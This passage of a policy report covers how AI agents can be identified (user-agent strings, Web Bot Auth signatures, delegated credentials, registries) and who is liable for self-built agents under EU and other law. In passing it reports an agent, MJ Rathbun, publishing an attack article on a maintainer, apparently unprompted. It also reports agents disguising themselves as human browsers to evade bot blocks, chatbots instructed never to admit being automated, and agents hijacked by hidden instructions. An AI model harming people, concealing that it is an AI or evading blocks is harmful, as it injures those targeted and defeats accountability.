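Six days after the article, the operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. It described a "social experiment" that ran on an isolated virtual machine, with separate accounts and models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied having ordered the article or read it before publication. Being able to post on the blog showed that the operator controlled the agent, but nobody could verify the rest. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had only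 pretended to be an AI. He had found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

### Three separate questions

Someone who encounters an unfamiliar agent may want to know whether it is an agent, which agent it is, and who is responsible for it. In Shambaugh's case, the agent's profile showed that it was an agent and its account name distinguished it from other agents on GitHub, but nobody publicly established who was responsible for it.

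A model's name is not enough to identify an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines a network intruder that appears in the logs as a version of Claude. The name identifies Anthropic as the developer, but a user who gave the agent bad instructions is more likely to be at fault. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such details "partial identifiers", since all agents built from the same release share them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate, lasting identifier for each running copy. If the shop ran two copies of its refund agent and someone hijacked one, a shared identifier wouldn't show which copy to stop.

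### Browser strings and address ranges

The oldest method relies on the program to identify itself. A web request normally includes a *User-Agent string*, a line of text that names the software sending it. A website can also check whether the request comes from an internet address published by the agent's maker.

Anyone can copy another program's user-agent string. IP addresses are harder to fake, but they often belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adds that buying a dedicated range is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, which rules it out for the shop.

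Only seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index published both stable user-agent strings, which identify the software making a request, and IP address ranges. Staufer and colleagues found that six explicitly used strings resembling Chrome's, together with residential or local IP addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. A Chrome-like string isn't always meant to deceive, since an agent may run Chrome's underlying software and identify it so that pages display correctly. But one product, Browser Use, advertises that it gets past systems designed to block bots.

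For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found "no documented default disclosure behavior". They summarise this by saying that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI, but some of the 21 may do so without documenting it. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so the shop would have to add an AI notice to its agent's emails itself, and EU law may require one. OpenClaw isn't among the 30 products, and its operators can usually present their agents however they like.

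Even a company that publishes its strings may not always use them. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and an agent-driven browser called Comet, publishes its strings. But Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic strings to evade blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, so it needn't follow restrictions written for crawlers. That argument may justify giving the assistant access, but not its failure to identify itself.

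### One signed request

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a string. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing *Web Bot Auth*, a proposed standard for signing automated web requests. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests.

Suppose a customer tells the shop that a lamp never arrived, and the refund agent checks the parcel carrier's website before paying. With Web Bot Auth, the check would go as follows:

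1. In advance, the shop's developer creates two linked keys. The harness keeps the private key, and the shop publishes the public key at a standard location on its website.
2. The harness prepares a request for the parcel's status and adds three lines. *Signature-Agent* gives the shop's web address. *Signature-Input* lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. *Signature* contains a code computed with the private key.
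3. The carrier's server fetches the public key from the shop's website, unless it already has a recent copy, and uses it to check the code. An impostor who copied the shop's address but lacked its private key would fail this check.
4. If the code is valid, the carrier logs the request under the shop's address and applies its own rules, such as a limit of 200 lookups a day.

The carrier now knows that someone with the shop's key signed the request. As Meunier and Major explain, the carrier still doesn't know who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the shop authorised the request. If a hidden instruction hijacked the refund agent, the harness would sign the attacker's requests too.

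The protection also depends on what the signature covers. It must cover the receiving website's name, but it need not cover the page or the contents of the request. If it covers only the name, someone who found a signed refund request in a log could change €38 to €380 and send it again before the signature expired. The shop can prevent this by also signing the page address and a hash of the contents. The draft standard recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare already checks these signatures and recommends that they last about one minute.

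If a thief steals the private key, the shop can remove the matching public key from its website. But other sites will keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the public key expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

The standard is behind schedule. Elimelech reports that the working group was due to submit its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but the September version was still a working draft. A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which operators can state an agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. A website can check who published the file, but not whether the stated purpose is true.

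### Credentials that name a user

A signature can show that a request came from the shop's software, but not which customer account the software may use. Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves this out. A *delegated credential* supplies this information by recording that a particular user has allowed a particular program to do certain things. Most delegated credentials use OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

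The shop's owner would sign in to the carrier's website and approve the refund agent's request to view parcels. The carrier would then issue a token, which the harness would attach to later requests. The carrier can tell from the token whose account is being used, which program is using it and what that program may do. The owner can cancel the token without changing the account's password. If the owner gave the agent the password instead, the carrier would probably mistake the agent for the owner.

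A delegated credential identifies a user only as well as the service does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that banks have to verify their customers, while many other services have only a pseudonym. GitHub could link everything MJ Rathbun did there to one account, but the account's name was invented. The paper also notes that no comparable login system exists for agents that deal directly with each other, or for other parties that might accept responsibility, such as an insurer.

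### Registered identifiers

The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would link an agent more directly to a responsible person. For example, an identifier attached to a purchase could connect the purchase to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and only certain parties would be able to see the identifier.

Chan and colleagues (2025) divide the task of identifying an agent into three parts. *Identity binding* verifies a person or company and links them to an agent. *Certification* backs up claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An *agent ID* holds this information for one running copy of the agent. They compare identity binding to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road.

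Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August workshop of 25 specialists. The shop would register its agent with an independent registry and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier, so the carrier and the bank can't match their records. The carrier could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's model and permissions. If the agent caused harm, the registry could disclose the shop's identity through a legal process.

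The design leaves open the hard problem of how to track agents that people copy, split into different versions or merge with others. It also depends on operators choosing to register, since industry adoption would be voluntary at first. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, suggests borrowing an incentive from company law by giving registered operators limited liability, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. An article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) draws on the rules for ships, aircraft and drones, and adds a power to suspend an agent.

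None of these schemes has a track record. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would work at scale, and listed cost and resistance to tampering among the open problems.

### An operator who doesn't want to be found

Web Bot Auth is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. MJ Rathbun's operator had separated the agent from their own identity and could have avoided each of these methods.

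| Method | What GitHub could have learned if the operator had cooperated | How the operator could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared string** | The requests came from an OpenClaw agent | Use a browser's string |
| **Signed requests** | The same signer was behind all the requests | Leave requests unsigned, or switch to a new web address |
| **Delegated credential** | The account holder had allowed the agent to act | Open an account under an invented name, as the operator did |
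| **Registered identifier** | A registry knew who the operator was | Don't register, or register under someone else's identity |

Only the registered identifier leads to a person, and the operator would have had a reason to get one only if GitHub refused or restricted agents without it. Likewise, none of the methods restrains an unwilling operator unless services treat agents without an identifier less favourably.

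Such a rule is hard to enforce because an agent without an identifier can pass for a person. Meunier and Major warn that nobody can infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since most web requests are unsigned. GitHub would therefore have to apply the rule to everybody, for example by limiting any account without a verified owner to one proposed code change a day. That limit would have slowed MJ Rathbun's contributions to other projects, but one article was enough to harm Shambaugh, and the operator could have published it through a company with looser rules.

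A signature would also have reached GitHub, not Shambaugh, who saw only the finished article. To help the people an agent writes about, GitHub would have to label the agent's posts, and the registry would have to accept requests from people who never dealt with the agent, which Hadfield and colleagues' design allows.

Identification is more practical where a service already checks its customers or handles few, valuable transactions. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials. The shop's agent can't issue card refunds without a payment account, which the shop would normally have to open under its real identity. An agent that only writes code and articles may never face an identity check.

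Chan and colleagues observe that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A website that refused unsigned agents today would turn away many useful ones, but operators have little reason to sign their agents while websites accept unsigned ones. Companies like Cloudflare could speed up adoption because they filter traffic for many websites at once.

### Privacy, anonymity and competition

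Someone who uses an agent to contact a doctor, a lawyer and a debt adviser may not want any organisation to hold a list of those contacts. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a central registry could expose such information. They recommend collecting little data, setting clear rules for who can use it and storing the most sensitive parts with a neutral third party. Together with pairwise identifiers, these measures would stop services from combining their records. The measures would offer less protection if someone broke into the registry or a government demanded its contents.

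Some uses don't require a registry. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for a website to admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying any request to a particular sender. The parcel carrier could use this to prevent overload. But it wouldn't help someone like Shambaugh find an agent's operator, so services that need someone to hold responsible would have to ask for more identifying information.

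Rules that apply to everyone also burden people who aren't using agents. Many contributors to free software work under pseudonyms, some for good reasons, and they would have to prove either who they are or that they are human. Chan and colleagues suggest that an identifier could reveal only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Shambaugh took a similar position, and let this operator stay anonymous while calling for rules that make agents traceable to their owners. An operator can be both traceable and publicly anonymous if a court or a registry can identify them without publishing the name.

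Identification could also favour large companies. If major websites accept only agents they recognise, products from OpenAI or Google will probably get in more easily than a lamp shop's own agent. The companies developing the standards have a stake in the outcome. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and Elimelech lists an Amazon employee as a co-author of the companion proposal.

The design of Web Bot Auth partly answers this concern. The shop only needs a website where it can publish its key, and doesn't have to negotiate with the carrier or buy its own range of internet addresses. For a small operator, that is cheaper than the older ways of proving where a request comes from. But the draft lets each website decide whom to admit, so the carrier could still turn away the refund agent even if its signature is valid.

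## Who is responsible for a self-built agent under EU law?

People who know which business runs an agent can contact it, but they may still not know what it owes them. In the European Union, most duties specific to AI come from the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which has no separate category for agents. The Act regulates *AI systems*, meaning machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions.

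*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents meet every part of this definition. They think the word "agent" was left out deliberately, because a definition based on function doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. The European Commission also thinks the existing definitions cover agents, although its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes its views on the subject as "only preliminary".

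According to Nannini and colleagues, the legal duties that apply to an agent depend mainly on the field it is used in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that issues refunds and one that screens job applicants can run on the same harness and model, but only the screening agent is *high-risk*. The Act uses this term for systems that need extra safeguards because they could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

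### Provider or deployer?

A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. One business can be both.

The shop is the provider of the self-hosted refund agent, because it had a freelance developer build the agent and uses it under the shop's name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the similar example of an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use. The shop is also the deployer, because it decides what the agent is for and how to use it. Its employees aren't separate deployers, and the shop remains the deployer even if contractors run the agent on its behalf. If the freelancer sold the same agent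 to ten shops under the freelancer's own brand, the freelancer would be the provider and the shops would be deployers.

Responsibility is less clear when the agent is built on a hosted low-code platform. According to the guidelines, a company that sells an AI agent is its provider when customers can use it without modifications or additional components. A customer that modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A shop that builds an agent in Copilot Studio fits neither description well. It doesn't train anything, but it writes the instructions, chooses the tools and connects the payment account.

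Microsoft could argue that the shop is the provider, since no refund agent existed until the shop's employee built one. The shop could answer that it only configured Microsoft's product as Microsoft intended. Microsoft's argument seems stronger, at least for an agent with its own purpose and tools. Microsoft would still be the provider of the platform.

| Party | Refund agent on a hosted platform | Refund agent on the shop's own machine |
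|---|---|---|
| **Shop** | Deployer, and probably provider of the finished agent | Provider and deployer |
| **Employee who builds it** | No separate role | No separate role |
| **Platform company** | Provider of the platform's own AI system | Plays no part |
| **Maintainer of a free framework** | Usually no role | Usually no role |
| **Model developer** | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Same, though some duties are lighter for open models |
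| **Hosting company** | Usually no role | Usually no role |

A model such as Claude falls under separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the system. Anthropic's compliance for Claude doesn't make the shop's agent compliant.

The two objects can also have different supervisors. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. An agent that Anthropic builds on Claude would normally come under the AI Office, while a shop's agent built on Claude comes under a national authority.

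### What the refund agent has to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower amount applies, so a shop with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €150,000.

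The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before these duties began. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. The Commission formally adopted them in November, and by 5 November its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page offered the official version in 23 languages. The guidelines are still not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

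The refund agent has to disclose that it is an AI, because it reads and answers customers' emails. The guidelines suggest a label at the top of an agent's email. A notice in the shop's terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is hidden metadata or a vague signature such as "your assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects some riskier situations, including complaints handling, to need reminders. The shop should therefore label every email about a refund.

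The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that don't qualify. The shop can also leave out the label if an employee properly reviews a reply and sends it as the customer's main contact. The owner's approval of refunds between €50 and €100 wouldn't count as such a review, because the owner checks the payment and not the email.

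The agent doesn't have to identify itself when it looks up a parcel on the carrier's website, because it isn't interacting with a person, but it does when it writes to the carrier's staff. Some builders can't predict whom their agent will contact, particularly if it is a general assistant such as OpenClaw. The Commission wants such agents to identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to reach a person.

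The agent must also disclose that it is automated when someone asks. The studio whose dating characters had instructions never to admit to being automated was in China, but it would still have broken this rule if it offered its apps in the EU.

The guidelines add that agents must disclose on whose behalf they act. The refund agent can do this by naming the shop. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, identified itself as an AI, but it would not have met this additional requirement because it did not name its operator. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with verifiable credentials, which would build on the technical identifiers that standards bodies are developing.

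The legal basis for this second disclosure is weaker. Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, but it doesn't mention the person behind it. The Commission says the addition is needed for transparency about delegated authority and accountability. The aim is sensible, but an operator who wanted to stay anonymous could argue in court that the guidelines go further than the Act.

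Article 50(2) separately requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The refund agent writes its own replies, so this duty probably applies to the shop too. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A small shop is unlikely to invent its own method for marking text and will depend on what its model provider offers. The Commission encourages model providers to build in such marking, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

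### How far the open-source exemption reaches

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. A licence qualifies if people can freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software. A licence that lets customers read the code but forbids them from reselling it probably doesn't qualify.

The exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems or systems that fall under Article 50. The Commission applies Article 50 to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with anyone else, so few agents are exempt. A free agent that sorts invoices every night and never exchanges messages with anyone might be. If its developer adds a chat window, the agent will probably lose the exemption, unless it is obvious to everyone likely to use it that they are dealing with an AI.

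Under the guidelines, developers who release free software, models or tools for others to build into an AI system have no Article 50 duties, provided the component isn't itself an AI system. The LangChain framework is an example, because it does nothing until a builder adds a model, tools and instructions.

OpenClaw is harder to classify. It can't infer anything without a model, which suggests it is a component. But it comes with a harness, a control panel and connections to chat services, and it needs only a key to a model to start answering messages. If an authority treated it as a complete AI system, the OpenClaw Foundation would have to build in disclosure even though the program is free. If it is a component, the duty falls on whoever turns it into a working agent, and the Commission only encourages makers of free components to include features that help with disclosure.

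A shop that builds a customer service agent from free components, such as LangChain and an open-weight model, gains nothing from the exemption. It has the same Article 50 duties as a shop that rents every component.

### People who build agents for themselves

Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent at home to sort family photos has no duties as a deployer, because Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. According to the Commission's guidelines, an activity is professional if it brings a person regular economic benefit, so someone who sells restored lamps online every week can't rely on the exemption when using an agent for that business.

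The exemption doesn't extend to providers. In the Commission's example, a person makes a *deepfake*, a realistic but false image, for a private Christmas card. The person doesn't have to label it, but the company that provides the image generator still has to mark it. This division works well when a company supplies the system and a private person uses it.

A private person who builds an agent may also be its provider, since a hobbyist who assembles an agent and starts using it has arguably developed an AI system and put it into service. Read literally, the Act then requires the hobbyist to make the agent tell strangers that it is an AI, although it exempts the same person as a deployer. The Commission's examples of personal use don't settle the question because none of them involves someone building an AI system.

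MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a "social experiment". An operator in the EU could plausibly describe such a project as personal and non-professional. This uncertain duty would then be the only one left under the AI Act, unless the agent did something the Act prohibits. Other laws, such as those on defamation and data protection, would still apply.

### When the agent screens job applicants

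Suppose the shop, which now has 50 employees, advertises a job and receives 300 applications. The employee who built the refund agent copies it, connects the copy to the mailbox for applications, and tells it to score each CV and reject the weaker half. The model and the harness stay the same, but the new agent is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment and selection as high-risk uses.

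Asking a manager to approve each rejection wouldn't change this. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls within Annex III. Every high-risk system must have human oversight, so a provider can't avoid the category by adding it. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) gives employers the same warning about tools that materially influence a person's decision.

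Article 6(3) allows an exemption for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. An agent that books interviews after a manager has chosen the candidates might qualify. The exemption never covers *profiling*, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's likely performance at work, so an agent that scores applicants almost certainly doesn't qualify. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

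The shop also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one summarises CVs, another scores the summaries and a third writes the rejections, the draft treats them as a single system. A booking agent would keep its exemption only if it were separable from the others.

### How a business becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a business takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

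- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these rules matters most for people who build on low-code platforms. Suppose a platform sells a general office assistant and its documentation consistently rules out use in recruitment. If the shop's employee turns the assistant into an agent that screens job applicants, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system. With the self-hosted version, the shop is already the provider because it built the agent, so Article 25 isn't needed to make it one.

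The shop would then have to manage the agent's risks, write technical documentation, set up a quality-management system and report serious incidents. It would also have to assess whether the agent meets the Act's requirements, though for recruitment it can do this without an outside inspector. Regulation 2026/1744 offers small businesses a simplified documentation form and lighter rules on quality management, but this is still a lot of work for a business that may have built the agent in an afternoon.

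A platform company could be the provider of a high-risk system if it advertises its platform for almost any purpose. Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes it. If the platform company is the provider, a shop that used the system for recruitment as advertised might be only a deployer.

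The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this passage as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing. This gives platforms a strong reason to clearly rule out such uses. The presumption would help a shop that relied on an advertisement, but not one that ignored an explicit exclusion.

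Regulation 2026/1744 strengthens that incentive. When another business becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider normally has to supply documentation, describe known limitations and give targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A shop that ignores the restriction therefore takes on all of a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

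Suppliers of parts also have duties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, points out that Article 25(4) covers third parties that supply tools, services or components for high-risk systems, and that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give. Regulation 2026/1744 exempts publicly available free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose AI models.

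LangChain's maintainers therefore need no agreement with the shop about the free framework, but the developer of an open-weight model apparently does need one. In practice, a shop that downloads such a model accepts a standard licence and never speaks to the developer, so it is hard to see how the two would reach a written agreement on technical help.

Some of these questions will stay open until the European Commission finishes its guidance. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, it extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published that version by early December. The draft mentions separate guidelines on Article 25, which were still being prepared. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with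 clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's plans, along with guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. Which other parties should carry these duties is a question for new legislation.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The shop doesn't yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III uses, including recruitment, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

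According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation making this change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

Systems already in lawful use before the relevant date have a further grace period until their design changes significantly. A screening agent the shop starts using in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for some time. But self-built agents change often, and replacing the model or letting the agent reject people without review might well count as a significant change. The shop would do better to prepare for the rules than to avoid improving its agent to keep the grace period.

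Applicants have some protection in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers. The article generally forbids decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An agent that rejects half the applicants without human involvement could break that rule today. Discrimination law also applies whether a person or an agent makes the selection.

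### Logs and human oversight

The refund agent has no logging duty under the AI Act, because it isn't high-risk. From December 2027, Article 12 will require the screening agent to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow the provider and deployer to monitor how the system works.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If the shop uses a hosted platform, the platform company may hold some of the logs, so the shop should check how long the company keeps them. If the shop runs the agent on its own computer, it has to arrange storage itself. Data-protection law still limits how long the shop can keep applicants' personal details.

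Article 12 doesn't prescribe a format or require the shop to save every prompt. But a trace with only timings and token counts would probably not be enough, because it wouldn't show that the agent had started giving low scores to everyone with a career gap. The shop would need to record at least the score, the versions of the instructions and the model, and a protected reference to the application.

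Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to notice *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An "approve" button alone would only weakly meet these requirements. A manager who confirms 150 rejections in a row is likely to miss bad ones, just as most of Anthropic's testers missed a dangerous command. The shop could have the manager read a random sample of applications before seeing the scores, and authorize the manager to suspend the agent. The shop also needs a stop control that works outside the chat, unlike the one Summer Yue tried to use.

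The deployer must also inform people about some uses of high-risk systems. The shop must tell applicants that the agent helps decide on their applications. If an agent affects current staff, for example by ranking them for promotion, the shop must inform them and their representatives before it starts using the agent.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An agent can pass an assessment and later behave differently, for example because it has built up a memory of earlier cases. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

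The Act's rule on substantial modifications creates the difficulty. A provider may plan for some changes when it first assesses a system, but an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. Suppose the screening agent remembers which candidates managers invited and gradually begins to favour people from nearby towns. If the shop can't establish when or why the scores changed, it can't show that the original assessment covered the change.

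This conclusion applies only to drift that nobody can trace. The shop could keep the same model version, record every change to the instructions and clear the agent's memory after each application. It could also run the same 50 test applications through the agent every month and compare the scores. These steps would make most changes visible, though they wouldn't prove that the agent complied with the Act. They are harder with a rented model, because the provider may withdraw the version that the shop tested.

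The paper dates from April 2026, when most of the technical standards for high-risk systems were still confidential drafts. The European standards bodies aimed to finish them by the end of the year, and the finished standards may give builders a clearer way to handle drift. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, expected that the standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

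They advise starting with a complete inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The shop's inventory could fit on one page. It would say that the agent reads the applications mailbox, stores scores in the staff records, writes to candidates and affects everyone who applies. They also identify limiting an agent's access as a central cybersecurity issue, and say the limits should be enforced outside the model, like a refund limit in the harness.

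### Who pays for the damage?

The AI Act lets authorities fine a business, but doesn't set out how an injured person gets compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with part of that question. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A business that develops software for its own use can also be a manufacturer, so the shop could be liable for an agent it never sold.

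However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals: death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It excludes property used only for professional purposes. If a commercial agent wiped a family's photos, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. If the refund agent wrongly refused a customer €38, the loss would be purely financial, and the customer would have to rely on contract or consumer law. An applicant who suffered discrimination would also need a different law, because discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim under the directive.

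The directive therefore adds little protection for the people whom the shop's two agents are most likely to harm. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Logs can matter in a product liability case. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. That presumption doesn't apply to logs that never existed, but a court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A builder without logs would have trouble rebutting this second presumption.

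Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer publishes a file-sorting tool, and a company includes it in an agent that it sells to families. If a defect in the tool destroys a family's photos, the family can claim compensation from the company but not from the volunteer. If the family had downloaded the free tool directly, it could not claim from anyone under the directive.

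### Security duties for those who sell agents

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for software and connected devices that companies supply on the EU market. It doesn't apply to a shop that builds an agent only for its own use. A builder who sells installable refund agents to other shops is a manufacturer and must therefore design them securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

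Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. For a high-risk agent, it overlaps with the AI Act, and Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

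The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover purely online services, but it does cover remote processing that a product needs to work. A hosted low-code platform may therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a similar program customers install themselves. Article 26, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 26 Guidance* (2024), requires the Commission to publish guidance on this difficult boundary, with particular attention to remote processing and open-source software.

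Open-source software falls under the full rules only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the software is one sign, and using it to bring in customers for a paid service can be another. LangChain gives away its framework but sells LangSmith, so it may count as a manufacturer. A volunteer who publishes a skill on ClawHub and earns nothing from it would not count as one.

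The act also creates a category with lighter duties, the *open-source software steward*, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. The OpenClaw Foundation would probably qualify. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities, but authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules.

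This distinction affects who has to correct unsafe defaults. Manufacturers must generally supply products with secure default settings, so a company that sold a packaged version of OpenClaw would find it hard to justify leaving the sandbox off. It would also have to check the open-source parts it included. The Foundation, as a steward, wouldn't have the same duty, so a shop owner who downloaded OpenClaw directly from the project could still get it with the sandbox off.

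## What do other jurisdictions require of those who build and run agents?

Few laws outside the EU are aimed at people who assemble agents. American states have passed AI laws, but these mostly cover companies that train very large models, or the use of AI in decisions such as hiring, so someone building a refund agent in the United States has to pay more attention to older laws on negligence, deception and computer misuse. China has a national policy on agents and is drafting binding rules, while Singapore offers advice. A shop that sells lamps abroad could come under several of these regimes at once.

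The table lists the measures that matter most to builders, along with some that a builder might wrongly expect to apply.

| Measure | Status | Whom it concerns | Does it reach a small builder? | Does it reach a builder abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Developers of the largest models | No | No |
| US negligence law, with California's AB 316 | Law | Anyone whose carelessness causes harm | Yes | If an American court has jurisdiction |
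| US federal law on deceptive practices | Law | Businesses | Yes | If harm in the US was foreseeable |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Law | Anyone who enters a computer without authorisation | Yes | Yes, but enforcement is difficult |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Law from January 2027 | Developers and users of systems that influence important decisions | Probably, if the agent influences such a decision | Probably, for decisions about people in Colorado |
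| US federal standards work on agents | Advice | Anyone who wants to use it | Only by choice | Only by choice |
| China's March 2026 notices on OpenClaw | Internal orders | Government bodies and state firms | No | No |
| China's May 2026 policy on agents | Government policy | Authorities and the agent industry | Lightly, for everyday uses | Unclear |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Advice | Organisations that deploy agents | Only by choice | Only by choice |

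### American laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

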